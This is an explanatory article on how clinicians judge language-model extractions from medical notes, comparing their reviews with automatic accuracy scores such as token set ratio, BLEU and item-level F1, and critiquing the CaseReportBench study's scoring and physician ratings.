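# How clinicians review medical extractions made by language models, and why their judgements differ from accuracy scores

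## What is a medical extraction, and what does a clinician check in it?

Doctors and nurses write down most of what they learn about a patient as free text, in admission notes, scan reports and discharge letters. A medical extraction turns part of that text into named fields, lists or short sections, each holding one kind of fact. Research staff have long done this by hand, which is slow and expensive for registries (databases of patients who share a condition). A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can do it in seconds, but someone then has to check whether it did so properly.

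Developers mostly compare the output with an answer that people prepared in advance and report a percentage, while clinicians read the output and judge whether they could rely on it with a patient waiting. The two assessments can disagree.

### One note, from text to fields

The following emergency department note is invented.

> 58-year-old man. Chest tightness since 06:00, came on while shovelling snow, lasted 20 minutes, eased with rest. No breathlessness, no fainting, no leg swelling. High blood pressure, type 2 diabetes. Father had a heart attack at 52. Takes metformin 500 mg twice daily, lisinopril 10 mg once daily. Penicillin allergy (rash). Chest clear, no wheeze. ECG normal. First troponin normal, repeat due 13:00.

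Troponin is a protein that leaks into the blood from damaged heart muscle. Its level can take hours to rise, so a normal first result does not rule out a heart attack, and the doctor has ordered a second test.

This note is the source. Before a model can extract anything from it, someone has to write a schema, which lists the fields the model may fill and the kind of content each may hold. Here is a small schema, with an imaginary model's output beside it.

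| Field | Permitted content | Model output |
|---|---|---|
| Main complaint | one short phrase | chest tightness |
| Onset | a time | 06:00 |
| Symptoms denied | list | breathlessness |
| Past medical history | list | high blood pressure; type 2 diabetes; heart attack |
| Medications | list, with dose and frequency | metformin 500 mg twice daily; lisinopril 10 mg once daily |
| Allergies | list | penicillin |
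| Test results | list | ECG normal; first troponin normal |
| Tests still due | list, with times | (empty) |

Ten of the eleven entries are correct. The heart attack entry is wrong because it was the patient's father who had the heart attack. Three facts are also missing: the patient denied fainting and leg swelling, and the second troponin test is due at 13:00.

The error is partly due to the schema, which has no field for family history and so no proper place for the father's heart attack. Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026), in *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, guarded against this by marking each entry of past history as the patient's or a relative's. Empty fields are a subtler problem. Zhang, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *CaseReportBench*, a test set of 138 published case reports on rare diseases, told their models to return an empty list wherever the text held nothing relevant. This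 is sensible, but an empty list under "Tests still due" looks the same whether no test was due or the model overlooked one.

How much each error matters depends on who uses the table. The doctor who takes over at noon needs to know what to do before one o'clock, so the missing troponin test is the worst error for that doctor. A researcher counting penicillin allergies across ten thousand such notes would never notice the omission. A researcher studying repeat heart attacks would wrongly include this man.

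Much of the published work on extraction is meant for researchers. In *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (2026), Zhong, Porto and colleagues extracted eight variables from 2,416 reports on stroke procedures, for use in research and registries. Fields of this kind are less simple than they look. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2026), a Stanford study of clinic notes on interstitial lung disease (a family of conditions that inflame or scar the lungs), used ten main fields that took only a yes or a no. Plain questions gave poor results at first, so the team attached a list of rules to each one, and which answers count as correct depends on those rules. For example, a patient who takes the drug nintedanib counts as having the disease, and a visit to the emergency room does not count as a hospital stay.

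### Extraction and summary

Extractions can differ in how closely they follow the wording of the source. In verbatim extraction, the model copies words from the note into fixed fields, so a field might contain "eased with rest". A structured summary keeps the fields but rewords and condenses their contents, so the "Heart" field might read "exertional chest tightness, ECG and first troponin normal". A narrative summary describes the patient's case in connected prose, without fields.

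Real systems mix these. Zhang and colleagues' instructions allowed both direct quotations and "clear deductions" from the text. Schwethelm and colleagues broke most parts of a discharge summary into fields but left three parts, including the account of the hospital stay, in the clinicians' own words, because those passages varied too much to divide reliably. Rewording can lose information even when it is accurate. Schwethelm and colleagues' instructions for the physical examination turn a phrase such as "No wheezing" into the status "Normal", with no findings listed. The invented patient's lungs would be recorded as "Normal", which is true, but a later reader could no longer tell that anyone had listened for a wheeze.

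The distinction also affects how much of the evidence applies to extractions. Extraction studies usually count right and wrong answers, as the review *Natural Language Processing Applied to Psychiatric Clinical Notes* describes. Another review, *Operationalizing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Data Extraction*, included only studies that reported quantitative scores. Much of what clinicians have said about model output concerns summaries, or notes that software drafts from a recorded consultation. For example, two clinicians rated 104 summaries against the patients' records in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025), and seven physicians completed 779 evaluations of model-written summaries for *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025).

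Much of this should carry over to extraction. A wrong dose or a missing allergy is an error whether the output is a paragraph or a set of fields, and a reviewer finds it the same way, by checking the source.

Judgements about inference probably transfer poorly from drafted notes to extractions, because clinicians expect a drafted note to contain some inference. If a patient describes burning stomach pain and months of daily ibuprofen, the note can propose a peptic ulcer, as a doctor would, even if nobody said "ulcer". *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), a study by the company Augnito, used a second model to check for hallucinations in 100 consultations. The model marked 35% of the content as hallucination when it flagged every claim that the speakers had not stated outright, but only 9% when its instructions accepted reasonable medical inference. Human annotators found 10%. Zhang and colleagues,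 by contrast, told their models not to suggest any condition that the text did not explicitly contain. A tolerance for inference that suits a drafted note would therefore be too generous for a verbatim field. Ratings of how well a summary is organised probably transfer poorly too, since the schema already sets the order of an extraction.

### Two ways of checking

The first way needs a reference answer, a human-made answer that a computer can compare with the model's. In the Stanford study, three lung specialists independently answered ten questions about each of 100 notes, without seeing the models' answers. They then met and agreed on one answer to each question, which was laborious but gave the team 1,000 reference answers. Twelve models answered every question ten times, and a computer could mark all 120,000 of their answers against the reference answers, more than any panel of physicians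 would read.

The reference answer can be unreliable because people produce it from an imperfect record. Individually, the three specialists matched their later consensus 96.2% of the time. They sometimes failed to follow the rules or missed a fact deep in a long note. The hardest question for the models was whether the patient's breathing symptoms had got worse, because the notes were inconsistent. Several recorded more coughing in the history and then described the patient as "clinically stable" in the plan. In such cases the reference answer depends on which statement the specialists chose to follow, and a model that follows the other is marked wrong.

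The second way is for a clinician to read the extraction beside the source. This needs no answer agreed in advance, and it allows judgements that have no single correct value, such as whether an error could hurt someone. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, call human review within a clinical workflow the gold standard, but warn that it is hard to scale and that reviewers may not reach consensus. Software can make the reading quicker. Clinicians who tried Libretto, the extraction tool in *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026), liked being able to jump from an entry to the passage behind it, and one said "that makes it easy to verify". Such a link helps a reviewer check the father's heart attack against the note, but it doesn't help with the troponin test, because an omitted fact has no entry to click on.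 To find an omission, the reviewer has to read the whole note.

Studies tend to choose between the two methods according to the task. In *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital*, a typical example, evaluators scored extraction against reference answers and kept structured expert review for open-ended output such as generated text. When studies divide the methods this way, clinicians seldom judge extractions. Zhang and colleagues used both methods on extractions. They scored their models automatically, then asked two physicians to rate the extractions that one of the models had made from five of the case reports.

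### What the reviewer rates

The physicians' form in that study had twelve items. Four covered practicality, fit with the clinical context, consistency between cases and overall performance. The other eight covered qualities that come up repeatedly when clinicians review model output, and each has a specific meaning for the chest-pain note.

| Criterion | What the reviewer asks | In the invented example |
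|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of key facts | Are the important facts right? | One is wrong: the heart attack was the father's |
| Omissions | Is anything missing that belongs there? | The repeat troponin test and two denied symptoms |
| Readability | Can a busy reader take it in at once, without doubt about the meaning? | Yes |
| Conciseness | Is it free of padding and repetition? | Yes |
| Actionability | Can a clinician decide or do something on the strength of it? | Only in part: nothing prompts the 13:00 test |
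| Severity of errors | How much harm could the errors do? | Possibly a lot, if the man goes home without the second test |
| Hallucination | Does it contain anything that the source does not support? | Yes, a heart attack that this patient never had |
| Trust | Would the clinician rely on it without going back to the source? | Probably not, after finding the first mistake |

The rows overlap. One false entry counts against both accuracy and hallucination, and one missing test counts against three rows. Neither error affects readability or conciseness, so a reviewer who cared mainly about clear, short output would think well of this extraction. Other forms divide the criteria differently. With the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument, reviewers judge whether a summary is "thorough", which covers omissions, and whether it is "comprehensible", "succinct" and "useful".

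Reviewers usually answer on a five-point scale, called a Likert scale. *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* uses an older questionnaire that rates nine qualities from 1 (not at all) to 5 (to an extreme degree), for a total between 9 and 45. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, a comparison of products that draft notes from consultations, uses a ten-quality version with a maximum of 50. A note can get a high total even if it is inaccurate. With a 1 for accuracy and a 5 for everything else, it scores 41 out of 45. The direction of the scale can also change within a form. On the one Zhang and colleagues' physicians used, a high number was good for readability but bad for severity of errors.

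A rating is one person's opinion, so studies ask two or more people and report inter-rater agreement, meaning how often they independently give the same judgement. Chance agreement inflates the raw percentage. Suppose two reviewers each check 200 fields and each mark 20 as wrong. If both had picked their 20 at random, they would still agree on about 164 fields, or 82%, because most fields pass. If they actually agree on 182, or 91%, their agreement is halfway between 82% and 100%, so Cohen's kappa, the most common correction for chance, is 0.5. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

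The Stanford lung specialists had high agreement before they conferred, scoring 0.88 on a version of kappa for more than two people. Their questions had yes-or-no answers and written rules, and agreement is lower on harder material. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025) used pathology and radiology reports from three countries. Agreement between their human annotators ranged from 0.68 to 0.88 on scores that are not kappas but also have a maximum of 1. For English reports on soft-tissue tumours, the annotators scored 0.73 and the best model scored 0.76, so the model was about as close to the agreed answer as the annotators had been to each other. A higher model score on those reports would be hard to interpret.

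Agreement scores that correct for chance can be low even when reviewers judge summaries similarly. Among the physicians who rated summaries for the 2025 instrument, corrected agreement was only 0.15 on "comprehensible", against 0.66 on "succinct". Nobody gave any summary a 1 for comprehensibility, and at least half of the ratings were 5. When nearly all ratings are high, most of the agreement would be expected by chance, so the corrected score drops sharply.

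The same physicians needed about ten minutes for each evaluation, which included reading some 3,000 words of notes alongside the summary. Schwethelm and colleagues ran their extraction over 300,720 hospital discharge summaries for less than €1,900 in fees. At ten minutes each, one physician working 2,000 hours a year would need 25 years to check them all. Instead, three doctors checked 171 cases for each section that a model had helped to extract, and the accuracy of the rest is estimated from that sample.

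## What do automatic accuracy scores count?

A computer needs a rule for how closely an extraction must match the reference answer to count as correct. The usual rules give different scores to the same extraction, and several score a dangerous mistake higher than a harmless change of wording.

Suppose a patient has a fever and a headache. Meningitis can cause both and often makes the neck stiff, so the doctor examines the neck and finds that it moves freely. The reference answer for the symptoms field is "fever, headache, no neck stiffness". One model omits "no" and writes "fever, headache, neck stiffness" (output A), which reports a warning sign the patient does not have. Another writes "pyrexia, headache, no neck stiffness" (output B), which is correct because pyrexia is the medical term for fever.

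This table gives the scores of both outputs. A token is the unit that a score compares, here a whole word without its punctuation.

| Score | Formula | Output A (finding reversed) | Output B (synonym) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 if the texts are identical, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Levenshtein similarity | 1 − (character edits ÷ length of the longer text) | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Token precision | shared tokens ÷ tokens in the output | 1.00 | 0.80 |
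| Token recall | shared tokens ÷ tokens in the reference answer | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Token F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Token set ratio | highest of three comparisons, set out below | 100 | 90 |
| ROUGE-L | F1 on the longest series of words in the same order in both texts | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| ROUGE-2 | shared pairs of neighbouring words ÷ such pairs in the reference answer | 0.50 | 0.75 |
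| BLEU | average precision for runs of one to four words, reduced if the output is short | 0 | 0.67 |
| Item F1, marked by a clinician | F1 on whole facts instead of words | 0.67 | 1.00 |

### Characters and words

Exact match suits fields with only one right wording, such as a date or a yes-or-no answer. In free text, it marks nearly every answer wrong, including "headache, fever, no neck stiffness", which has the right facts in a different order from the reference answer.

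Levenshtein similarity is less strict. It depends on the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Turning the reference answer into output A takes three edits in a text of 34 characters (deleting "no" and a space), while turning "fever" into "pyrexia" takes six. The score therefore measures something like typing effort, and a few keystrokes can change the meaning a great deal. One extra zero turns metformin 500 mg into 5000 mg, and the similarity is still 0.94.

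Precision is the share of words in the output that also appear in the reference answer, so additions lower it. Recall is the share of words in the reference answer that also appear in the output, so omissions lower it. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high. Output A contains four of the five reference words and no others, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.8. Output B also contains four of the five, but its fifth word counts as an addition, so its precision and recall are both 0.8.

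Token-based scores give every word equal weight. "No" and "fever" each count as one word of five, although dropping "no" reverses a finding and replacing "fever" with a synonym changes nothing. The scores also ignore word order. A model that wrote "fever, no headache, neck stiffness" would get two of the three facts backwards but still score a perfect 1.0 for token precision, recall and F1.

### The token set ratio

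Zhang and colleagues used exact match, Levenshtein similarity and the token set ratio for their case reports. They sensibly wanted a lenient score, because two specialists who mark the same fact often choose different words. One might mark "progressive muscle weakness" and the other "muscle weakness over 5 years" without disagreeing about the patient. Exact match gives that pair a 0, and the token set ratio gives it a little over 70 out of 100.

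The score comes from a free software library built to compare ticket listings. SeatGeek's *FuzzyWuzzy*, the post that introduced the library, explains that the ticket site had to work out whether sellers' differently worded titles referred to the same event. One seller might list "Cirque du Soleil-Zarkana" while another added the city and the word "Matinee". For that task, extra words in one title mostly don't matter.

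In the library's source file, Cohen's *fuzz.py* (2011), the calculation has three steps.

1. Split each text into its distinct words, and separate the words that both texts share from the words that only one of them has.
2. Build three strings, with the words of each group in alphabetical order: the shared words alone, the shared words plus the reference answer's remaining words, and the shared words plus the output's remaining words.
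3. Compare the strings in pairs. The ratio for each pair is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total number of characters in both strings. The highest of the three ratios, times 100, is the score.

For output B the shared words are "headache neck no stiffness", which is 26 characters with the spaces. Adding "fever" makes 32 characters and adding "pyrexia" makes 34. The three comparisons are:

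- shared words against shared words plus "fever": 2 × 26 ÷ (26 + 32) = 0.90
- shared words against shared words plus "pyrexia": 2 × 26 ÷ (26 + 34) = 0.87
- the two longer strings against each other: 2 × 28 ÷ (32 + 34) = 0.85

The highest is 0.90, so output B scores 90.

For output A the shared words are "fever headache neck stiffness". The reference answer has one word left over, "no", and the output has none. The third string is therefore the same as the first, and their ratio is 1. The other two comparisons give 0.95, but only the highest ratio counts, so output A scores 100.

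Any output that contains only words from the reference answer also scores 100. "Headache" scores 100 against "fever, headache, no neck stiffness", and so does the single word "no". An output that repeats the whole reference answer and adds "seizures" also scores 100. According to the documentation of RapidFuzz, another library with the same function, a subset scores 100 "regardless of extra content in the longer string". In its example, "fuzzy was a bear but not a dog" matches "fuzzy was a bear" perfectly. The score falls only if each text has a word that the other lacks, as with "fever" and "pyrexia".

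A model that selects one correct token and stops gets full marks on the token set ratio, so Zhang and colleagues are too generous in describing it as a measure of how effectively a model selects the correct tokens from the reference text. Their account of the method also differs slightly from the code. It can be read as comparing the shared words and the two remainders with one another, but in the code every string starts with the shared words, which raises all three ratios.

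SeatGeek considered taking the average or the minimum of the three comparisons but kept the maximum because it worked best on real listings. The minimum would have been better at catching omissions, since it gives "headache" alone a score of 40. But it would not have helped with the missing "no", because output A would still score higher than output B, by 95 to 85.

### Phrases and meanings

*ROUGE* (2004) introduced four scores for summaries, which count the words, word pairs and word sequences that a computer's summary shares with summaries written by people. One of them, ROUGE-L, looks for the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Dropping a word doesn't change the order of the others, so ROUGE-L gives the neck-stiffness outputs the same scores as token F1 does.

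ROUGE-2 and BLEU rank the two outputs correctly. Both count matches between sequences of adjacent words, and the missing "no" breaks the phrases "headache no" and "no neck". BLEU is stricter because it multiplies the precisions for single words, pairs, triples and runs of four, then takes the fourth root. Output A's only run of four words doesn't occur in the reference answer, so its precision for runs of four is zero, which makes its BLEU score zero.

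This success depends on the order in which the reference answer happens to list the symptoms. If it had listed the same facts as "no neck stiffness, headache, fever", omitting "no" would have removed only the first word and left every remaining phrase intact. BLEU would then score the dangerous output, with its reversed finding, higher than the one with "pyrexia", at 0.78 against 0.67. The reversed finding would lose points only for being one word short. ROUGE-2 would give both 0.75.

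None of these scores accounts for synonyms such as "pyrexia" and "fever". BERTScore is an attempt to do so. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, and the similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their lists. Precision is the average similarity between each token in the output and its closest match in the reference answer. Recall is the average similarity between each token in the reference answer and its closest match in the output, and F1 combines the two as before. Using a synonym should therefore lower the score only slightly. But a missing "no" is still only one poor match among several good ones, so in a long text it hardly changes the average.

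*ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested several scores on chest X-ray reports. A language model rewrote real reports with one targeted change each, and experienced clinicians validated the results. For negation, ten pairs had a dangerous change, such as "No evidence of pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) becoming "Pneumothorax is present", and ten had a harmless one. Out of 100, BERTScore averaged 97.7 for the dangerous changes and 88.9 for the harmless ones. ROUGE-L gave 88.7 and 46.6, and BLEU gave 83.0 and 24.9.

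The study's design partly explains the size of those gaps. The team kept most of the surrounding text in the dangerous pairs and deliberately cut it from many of the harmless ones, so any score based on overlap was bound to be higher for the dangerous pairs. The 97.7 is still worrying on its own, because real extraction errors also tend to be one wrong word in an otherwise faithful text. CheXbert, a tool that extracts the status of 14 chest diseases from each report and compares the results, did better on the same pairs, scoring 69.2 for the dangerous changes and 83.8 for the harmless ones. However, it cannot detect errors outside its 14 labels.

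### Counting facts instead of words

An item-level score treats each extracted fact as right or wrong. It uses three counts: true positives (TP, facts correctly extracted), false positives (FP, entries that are wrong or unsupported) and false negatives (FN, facts the model missed). Precision is TP ÷ (TP + FP) and recall is TP ÷ (TP + FN).

The chest-pain extraction had ten correct entries, one false one (the father's heart attack) and three missing facts. Its precision is 10 ÷ 11, or 0.91, its recall is 10 ÷ 13, or 0.77, and its F1 is 0.83. Schwethelm and colleagues report the Jaccard index, TP ÷ (TP + FP + FN), as item-level accuracy. For the chest-pain note, it is 10 ÷ 14, or 0.71. The Jaccard index is lower than F1 for any extraction that is partly right, so "71% accuracy" in one paper and "an F1 of 0.83" in another may describe equally good extractions.

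Ordinary accuracy would also count true negatives, the facts that a model correctly left out. Schwethelm and colleagues point out that these are meaningless when the task is to extract everything in the text, because the list of things a note does not mention is endless. Counting them would also inflate the score. If someone listed 100 conditions that the chest-pain note never mentions and credited the model for leaving them out, its accuracy would rise from 71% to 96%. Yes-or-no fields are different because the model has to answer each one, even when the answer is "no".

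Item-level scoring ranks the neck-stiffness outputs correctly if the marker knows that pyrexia means fever. All three facts in output B are then correct, while output A has two correct facts, one false one and one missing, for an F1 of 0.67. A program that required identical wording would mark "pyrexia" wrong and give both outputs 0.67. In the study by Schwethelm and colleagues, doctors did the marking and made 13,744 item-level judgements.

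Even when doctors do the marking, the score depends on how errors are counted and which items are included. Schwethelm and colleagues count a fact whose meaning has changed as a single error, a false positive, which would raise output A's F1 to 0.80. They also leave out any item that a doctor marked as ambiguous. This makes little difference in most sections, but among discharge medications it removed 551 of 2,281 judgements, mostly because the notes gave incomplete doses. The reported 97.2% accuracy covers the rest. The exclusion seems fair, as the doctors agreed that the model had extracted what the notes contained, but a reader who sees only the percentage would not know that it leaves out about a quarter of the judgements.

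### Empty fields

Most patients have nothing to report in most fields. When the reference answer and the model's output are both empty, researchers have to decide how to score the match, and they usually give it full marks.

An agreement score can be high because neither reader marked anything. Before settling on reference answers, Zhang and colleagues compared what two specialists had independently marked in 138 case reports. Lymphatic findings had the best agreement of any category, with an average token set ratio of 98.6 and an exact match of 0.986. But the final reference answers have lymphatic findings in only two reports, and 136 ÷ 138 is 0.986. The specialists apparently matched on the 136 reports where neither marked anything, and scored zero on the other two. A separate comparison of the marked passages gave an F1 of 0.0. In the paper's table, the category has a 1.0 in the column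 for "none", which means that wherever one specialist marked a lymphatic finding, the other marked nothing, although Zhang and colleagues describe the category as showing perfect agreement.

The study must have used its own rule to give full marks for two empty fields, because Cohen's code returns 0 if either text is empty. RapidFuzz has two otherwise similar functions that treat a pair of empty texts differently, so a team's choice between them could change its results.

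Such a rule can give credit to a model that extracts nothing. In Zhang and colleagues' reference answers, each of the 14 categories is empty in an average of 52% of the reports. If they scored their models by the rule that seems to have applied to the specialists, a program that returned only empty lists would average about 52 out of 100. The best model they tested averaged 56. Reporting the score for filled categories separately would remove the problem.

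Schwethelm and colleagues also count a case as correct if it has no items and no omissions. Their version of the rule is safer because a doctor has read the source and confirmed that nothing is missing.

### From single facts to whole records

A model can score 95% on individual items and still make mistakes in nearly half of patients' records. Suppose each record has 12 items, each with a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent. The chance that all 12 are right is 0.95^12, or about 54%, so about 46% of records would contain at least one mistake.

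Errors are usually not independent. In Schwethelm and colleagues' data, past medical history was 95.2% accurate by item, with about 12.5 items per case. If errors were independent, 54% of cases would be error-free, but the doctors judged 72.8% to be error-free. This is probably because errors cluster in messier histories, where one confusing passage can cause several, and because short histories contain fewer items to get wrong. The physical examination had the same item-level accuracy and more items per case, yet 80.7% of cases were error-free, so item-level accuracy is a poor guide to how many records contain no errors.

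A "case" in that study is only one section of one patient's discharge summary. Requiring all ten reviewed sections to be right is a stricter test. If errors in different sections were unrelated, 38% of summaries would pass it, which is the product of the ten case-level figures. The true share is probably higher, since a difficult summary is likely to cause errors in several sections at once.

Which level to report depends on what the extraction is for. Schwethelm and colleagues treat item-level accuracy as the main figure for research on groups of patients, and case-level accuracy as a conservative lower bound. This suits a researcher counting penicillin allergies, who uses one field from each record and is unaffected by a wrong dose elsewhere. But pooling all items gives long records more weight. A patient with 40 medicines counts 20 times as much as a patient with two, so the figure mostly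 reflects accuracy on sicker patients' records.

Case-level accuracy is closer to what matters to a doctor treating one patient, because any entry in the medication list might affect the next prescription. But it can be too harsh for this purpose. The errors in Schwethelm and colleagues' examples include an extraction that called a patient's stents "coronary" when the source gave no location, and a medication list that omitted the patient's insulin. Either one would fail a whole case, while at item level each counts as a single error.

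Many uses fall between the two. A researcher who selects patients by diagnosis, medication and smoking status needs all three fields to be right. If each field is 95% accurate and errors are independent, all three are right for 86% of patients.

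## What did physicians say about extractions that had already been scored?

In CaseReportBench, Zhang and colleagues scored their models automatically and also had physicians rate one model's output. The physicians were fairly happy with that output, though the model's automatic scores were mediocre. None of the models had high token-level accuracy, so the study can't support the conclusion that "high token-level accuracy does not always translate to clinically actionable outputs", although it may well be true.

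### The reports and the reference answers

The 138 case reports describe patients with inborn errors of metabolism, which are more than 1,450 genetic disorders that disrupt the body's chemistry. Together they affect about one birth in 2,500, but each is rare, so a doctor who suspects one may have little to consult except published accounts of earlier patients. Zhang and colleagues collected open-access reports, removed sections such as reference lists, and kept the reports that named a condition in IEMbase, an expert-maintained database of 1,907 metabolic and similar-looking disorders.

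The 14 categories are adapted from a hospital form for assessing inpatients. Ten are body systems, such as the heart or the skin. The other four are vital signs and blood findings, laboratory tests and imaging, pregnancy, and history. Two rare-disease specialists, both co-authors of the paper, independently marked the passages that belonged in each category.

The specialists' average token set ratio was 74.7 before they discussed any differences. The table compares some of the categories. The F1 column is a separate measure of how well the marked passages agreed, and the last column gives the share of reports with an entry in the final reference answers.

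| Category | Token set ratio | Exact match | F1 on marked passages | Reports with an entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 42.5 | 0.007 | 0.57 | 98.6% |
| Laboratory and imaging | 54.9 | 0.036 | 0.55 | 98.6% |
| Endocrine | 70.3 | 0.565 | 0.18 | 29.0% |
| Respiratory | 91.3 | 0.819 | 0.36 | 17.4% |
| Pregnancy | 93.0 | 0.703 | 0.54 | 31.2% |
| Lymphatic | 98.6 | 0.986 | 0.00 | 1.4% |

Blank fields account for the lymphatic average of 98.6, and they raised other averages too. The respiratory category is blank in 82.6% of the final reference answers, and the specialists had an exact match in 81.9% of reports, so nearly all of those matches were probably blanks. Almost every report contains some history, so blanks hardly raised that category's average. As a result, history has the lowest token set ratio of the 14 categories, even though it has the highest F1.

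The team then reconciled 422 instances in which the token set ratio was below 30. If an instance is one category in one report, that is 22% of the total. An author with clinical training reviewed them and discussed them with the two specialists, and the team clarified its guidelines during this process. Many disagreements were about which category a fact belonged in. An electrocardiogram, for example, could go under the heart or under laboratory and imaging.

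The threshold would have missed some disagreements, since "vomiting" scores 100 against "vomiting and diarrhea". This review could therefore have missed a specialist's omission if the specialist had marked something else in the same category.

The finished reference answers consist mostly of passages copied from the reports, and the same passage often appears more than once. In the dataset that Zhang and colleagues published, one patient is a 23-year-old woman who came to hospital with appendicitis and turned out to have a mitochondrial disease. The sentence about the infarction on her brain scan appears under neurology, under laboratory and imaging, and under the heart and circulation. A model that reported the infarction only under neurology would lose marks in the other two categories, though a doctor reading the whole extraction would probably not mind.

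### The automatic scores

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, and four models that anyone can download. Separate prompts for each category worked better than a single prompt covering every category, which failed with all five models. The physicians later rated output from Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. Each of its prompts covered one category and included two worked examples. Where a report's subheadings made the subject clear, the model received only the relevant sections.

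The next table gives that configuration's scores alongside the best results of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring models. The last column compares the specialists with each other before reconciliation.

| Score | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B (highest) | GPT-4o (lowest) | Two specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token set ratio | 50.4 | 56.5 | 31.1 | 74.7 |
| Levenshtein similarity | 0.363 | 0.454 | 0.135 | 0.705 |
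| Exact match | 0.285 | 0.383 | 0.046 | 0.489 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.331 | 0.427 | 0.079 | not reported |
| "Hallucination" | 53.0% | 38.6% | 84.9% | not reported |

Llama 3's token set ratio is slightly lower than the score of about 52 that empty lists alone would earn if blanks got full marks. Blanks do seem to have got full marks, because the specialists themselves almost never matched exactly on history or laboratory findings, and it is hard to see how a model could otherwise reach an exact match of 0.285 or 0.383.

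If so, Llama 3 must have put something in at least 45% of the fields that the specialists had left empty. The reference answers are empty in 52% of fields, so a model that left all of those empty would have an exact-match score of at least 0.52, but Llama 3 scored 0.285. Some of what it added was presumably true information in the wrong category, since the physicians noticed categorisation errors when they read the output.

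For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives at least 91%. This may reflect formatting more than medical content. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4o added details, merged others and departed from the required structure. With the single prompt, models sometimes returned the labels "error" and "Lab_Image" with nothing under either. That output contains no facts about the patient, but a program comparing text wouldn't treat it as a blank field. Zhang and colleagues think GPT-4o's low scores are probably due to strict scoring that penalises synonyms and rewording.

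Zhang and colleagues define hallucination as extracted information that is absent from the reference answers, so a true statement that neither specialist marked would count. Llama 3's 53% for hallucination therefore doesn't mean that it made up half of what it wrote. Other studies define hallucination very differently. The calculation also most likely counted whole categories rather than individual facts, because the study has 14 categories and nine combinations of model and prompt have exactly the same figure, 92.86%, which is 13 divided by 14.

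### The physicians' ratings

The same two specialist physicians who had made the reference answers rated Llama 3's extractions from five of the reports and added comments. The ratings below run from 1 to 5. The last column is based on the arrows in the published table, which show whether a higher or lower number is better.

| Criterion | Physician 1 | Physician 2 | Average | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
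| Accuracy of key information | 4 | 4 | 4 | higher |
| Critical omissions | 4 | 4 | 4 | higher |
| Readability | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | higher |
| Conciseness | 5 | 5 | 5 | higher |
| Practicality | 4 | 4 | 4 | higher |
| Actionability | 3 | 3 | 3 | higher |
| Severity of errors | 2 | 2 | 2 | lower |
| Tolerance for hallucination | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | lower |
| Trustworthiness | 4 | 4 | 4 | higher |
| Contextual appropriateness | 4 | 4 | 4 | higher |
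| Consistency across cases | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | higher |
| Overall performance | 4 | 4 | 4 | higher |

The two physicians found the output clear, easy to understand and more concise than their own expert annotations. They thought it could fit into clinical work, although the model had trouble with complex cases. Both rated actionability 3, the lowest rating on any criterion where a low number is clearly bad.

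The instructions to the model may partly explain that 3. The prompt for history included an instruction to focus on diagnosis and exclude all treatment details, and the single prompt for all categories had a similar rule. An extraction without treatments gives a doctor less to act on, however accurate it is. In addition, the sources were published accounts of patients whose doctors had usually already made the diagnosis, so it's unclear what action the physicians had in mind.

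The rating for hallucination is hard to interpret. The arrow indicates that lower is better, which would make 4.5 close to the worst possible result, but Zhang and colleagues praise the model's "good hallucination tolerance". The arrow makes sense for the other criterion in the same group, severity of errors, where they describe the clinical impact as low and the rating is 2. Perhaps the arrow applies only to severity, and a 4.5 for tolerance means that the physicians could tolerate whatever unsupported content they found. Zhang and colleagues leave the wording of the questions to a supplement and don't explain the discrepancy. Even if the favourable reading is right, the rating doesn't measure how much unsupported content there was.

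"Critical omissions" has a milder version of the same problem, because the name describes a fault but the arrow means that higher scores are better. A 4 presumably means that few important facts were missing.

The paper's comments on omissions are also confusing. Zhang and colleagues name the recognition of negative findings as a limitation of language models in the abstract, but in the results they list "handling omissions (e.g., negative findings)" among the "key improvements". The physicians had no earlier version to compare with, so this must mean improvements the model still needs. The same list includes contextual relevance, which the physicians had given a 4, so an extraction can get a 4 on this form and still have a noticeable weakness.

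The specialists did mark negative findings in the reference answers. The published dataset has "no hyperglycemia" as one patient's only endocrine entry, and *loq triples*, a later dataset built from the same reports, includes "no hirsutism" (no excess hair growth) under dermatology. Counting how many of the negative entries each model found would have shown how serious the problem was, but Zhang and colleagues report only overall scores and scores by category.

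There are also reasons for caution about the reviewers, who were co-authors and had a stake in the project. They knew which model's work they were judging, or at least had no second model to compare it with. They had annotated the same reports, so they were probably better than a newcomer at noticing missing facts. But they also already knew the patients' stories, which makes a short extraction easier to follow. A doctor new to the patient might have rated its readability below 4.5.

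The physicians gave identical ratings on nine of the twelve criteria and differed by one point on the other three. The ratings are labelled a consensus in the table's caption, so the physicians may have discussed them, which would make the agreement less impressive than if they had worked separately.

Zhang and colleagues also estimate that using a language model saved about 24 hours of annotation across the 138 reports, or roughly ten minutes per report. It is unclear whether this estimate accounts for the time a clinician would need to check the output.

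### Can the study support its conclusion?

To show that an extraction can have high token-level accuracy but poor actionability, a study needs at least one example. The best token set ratio in CaseReportBench was 56.5, and the model that the physicians rated had 50.4. They rated its actionability as middling rather than poor.

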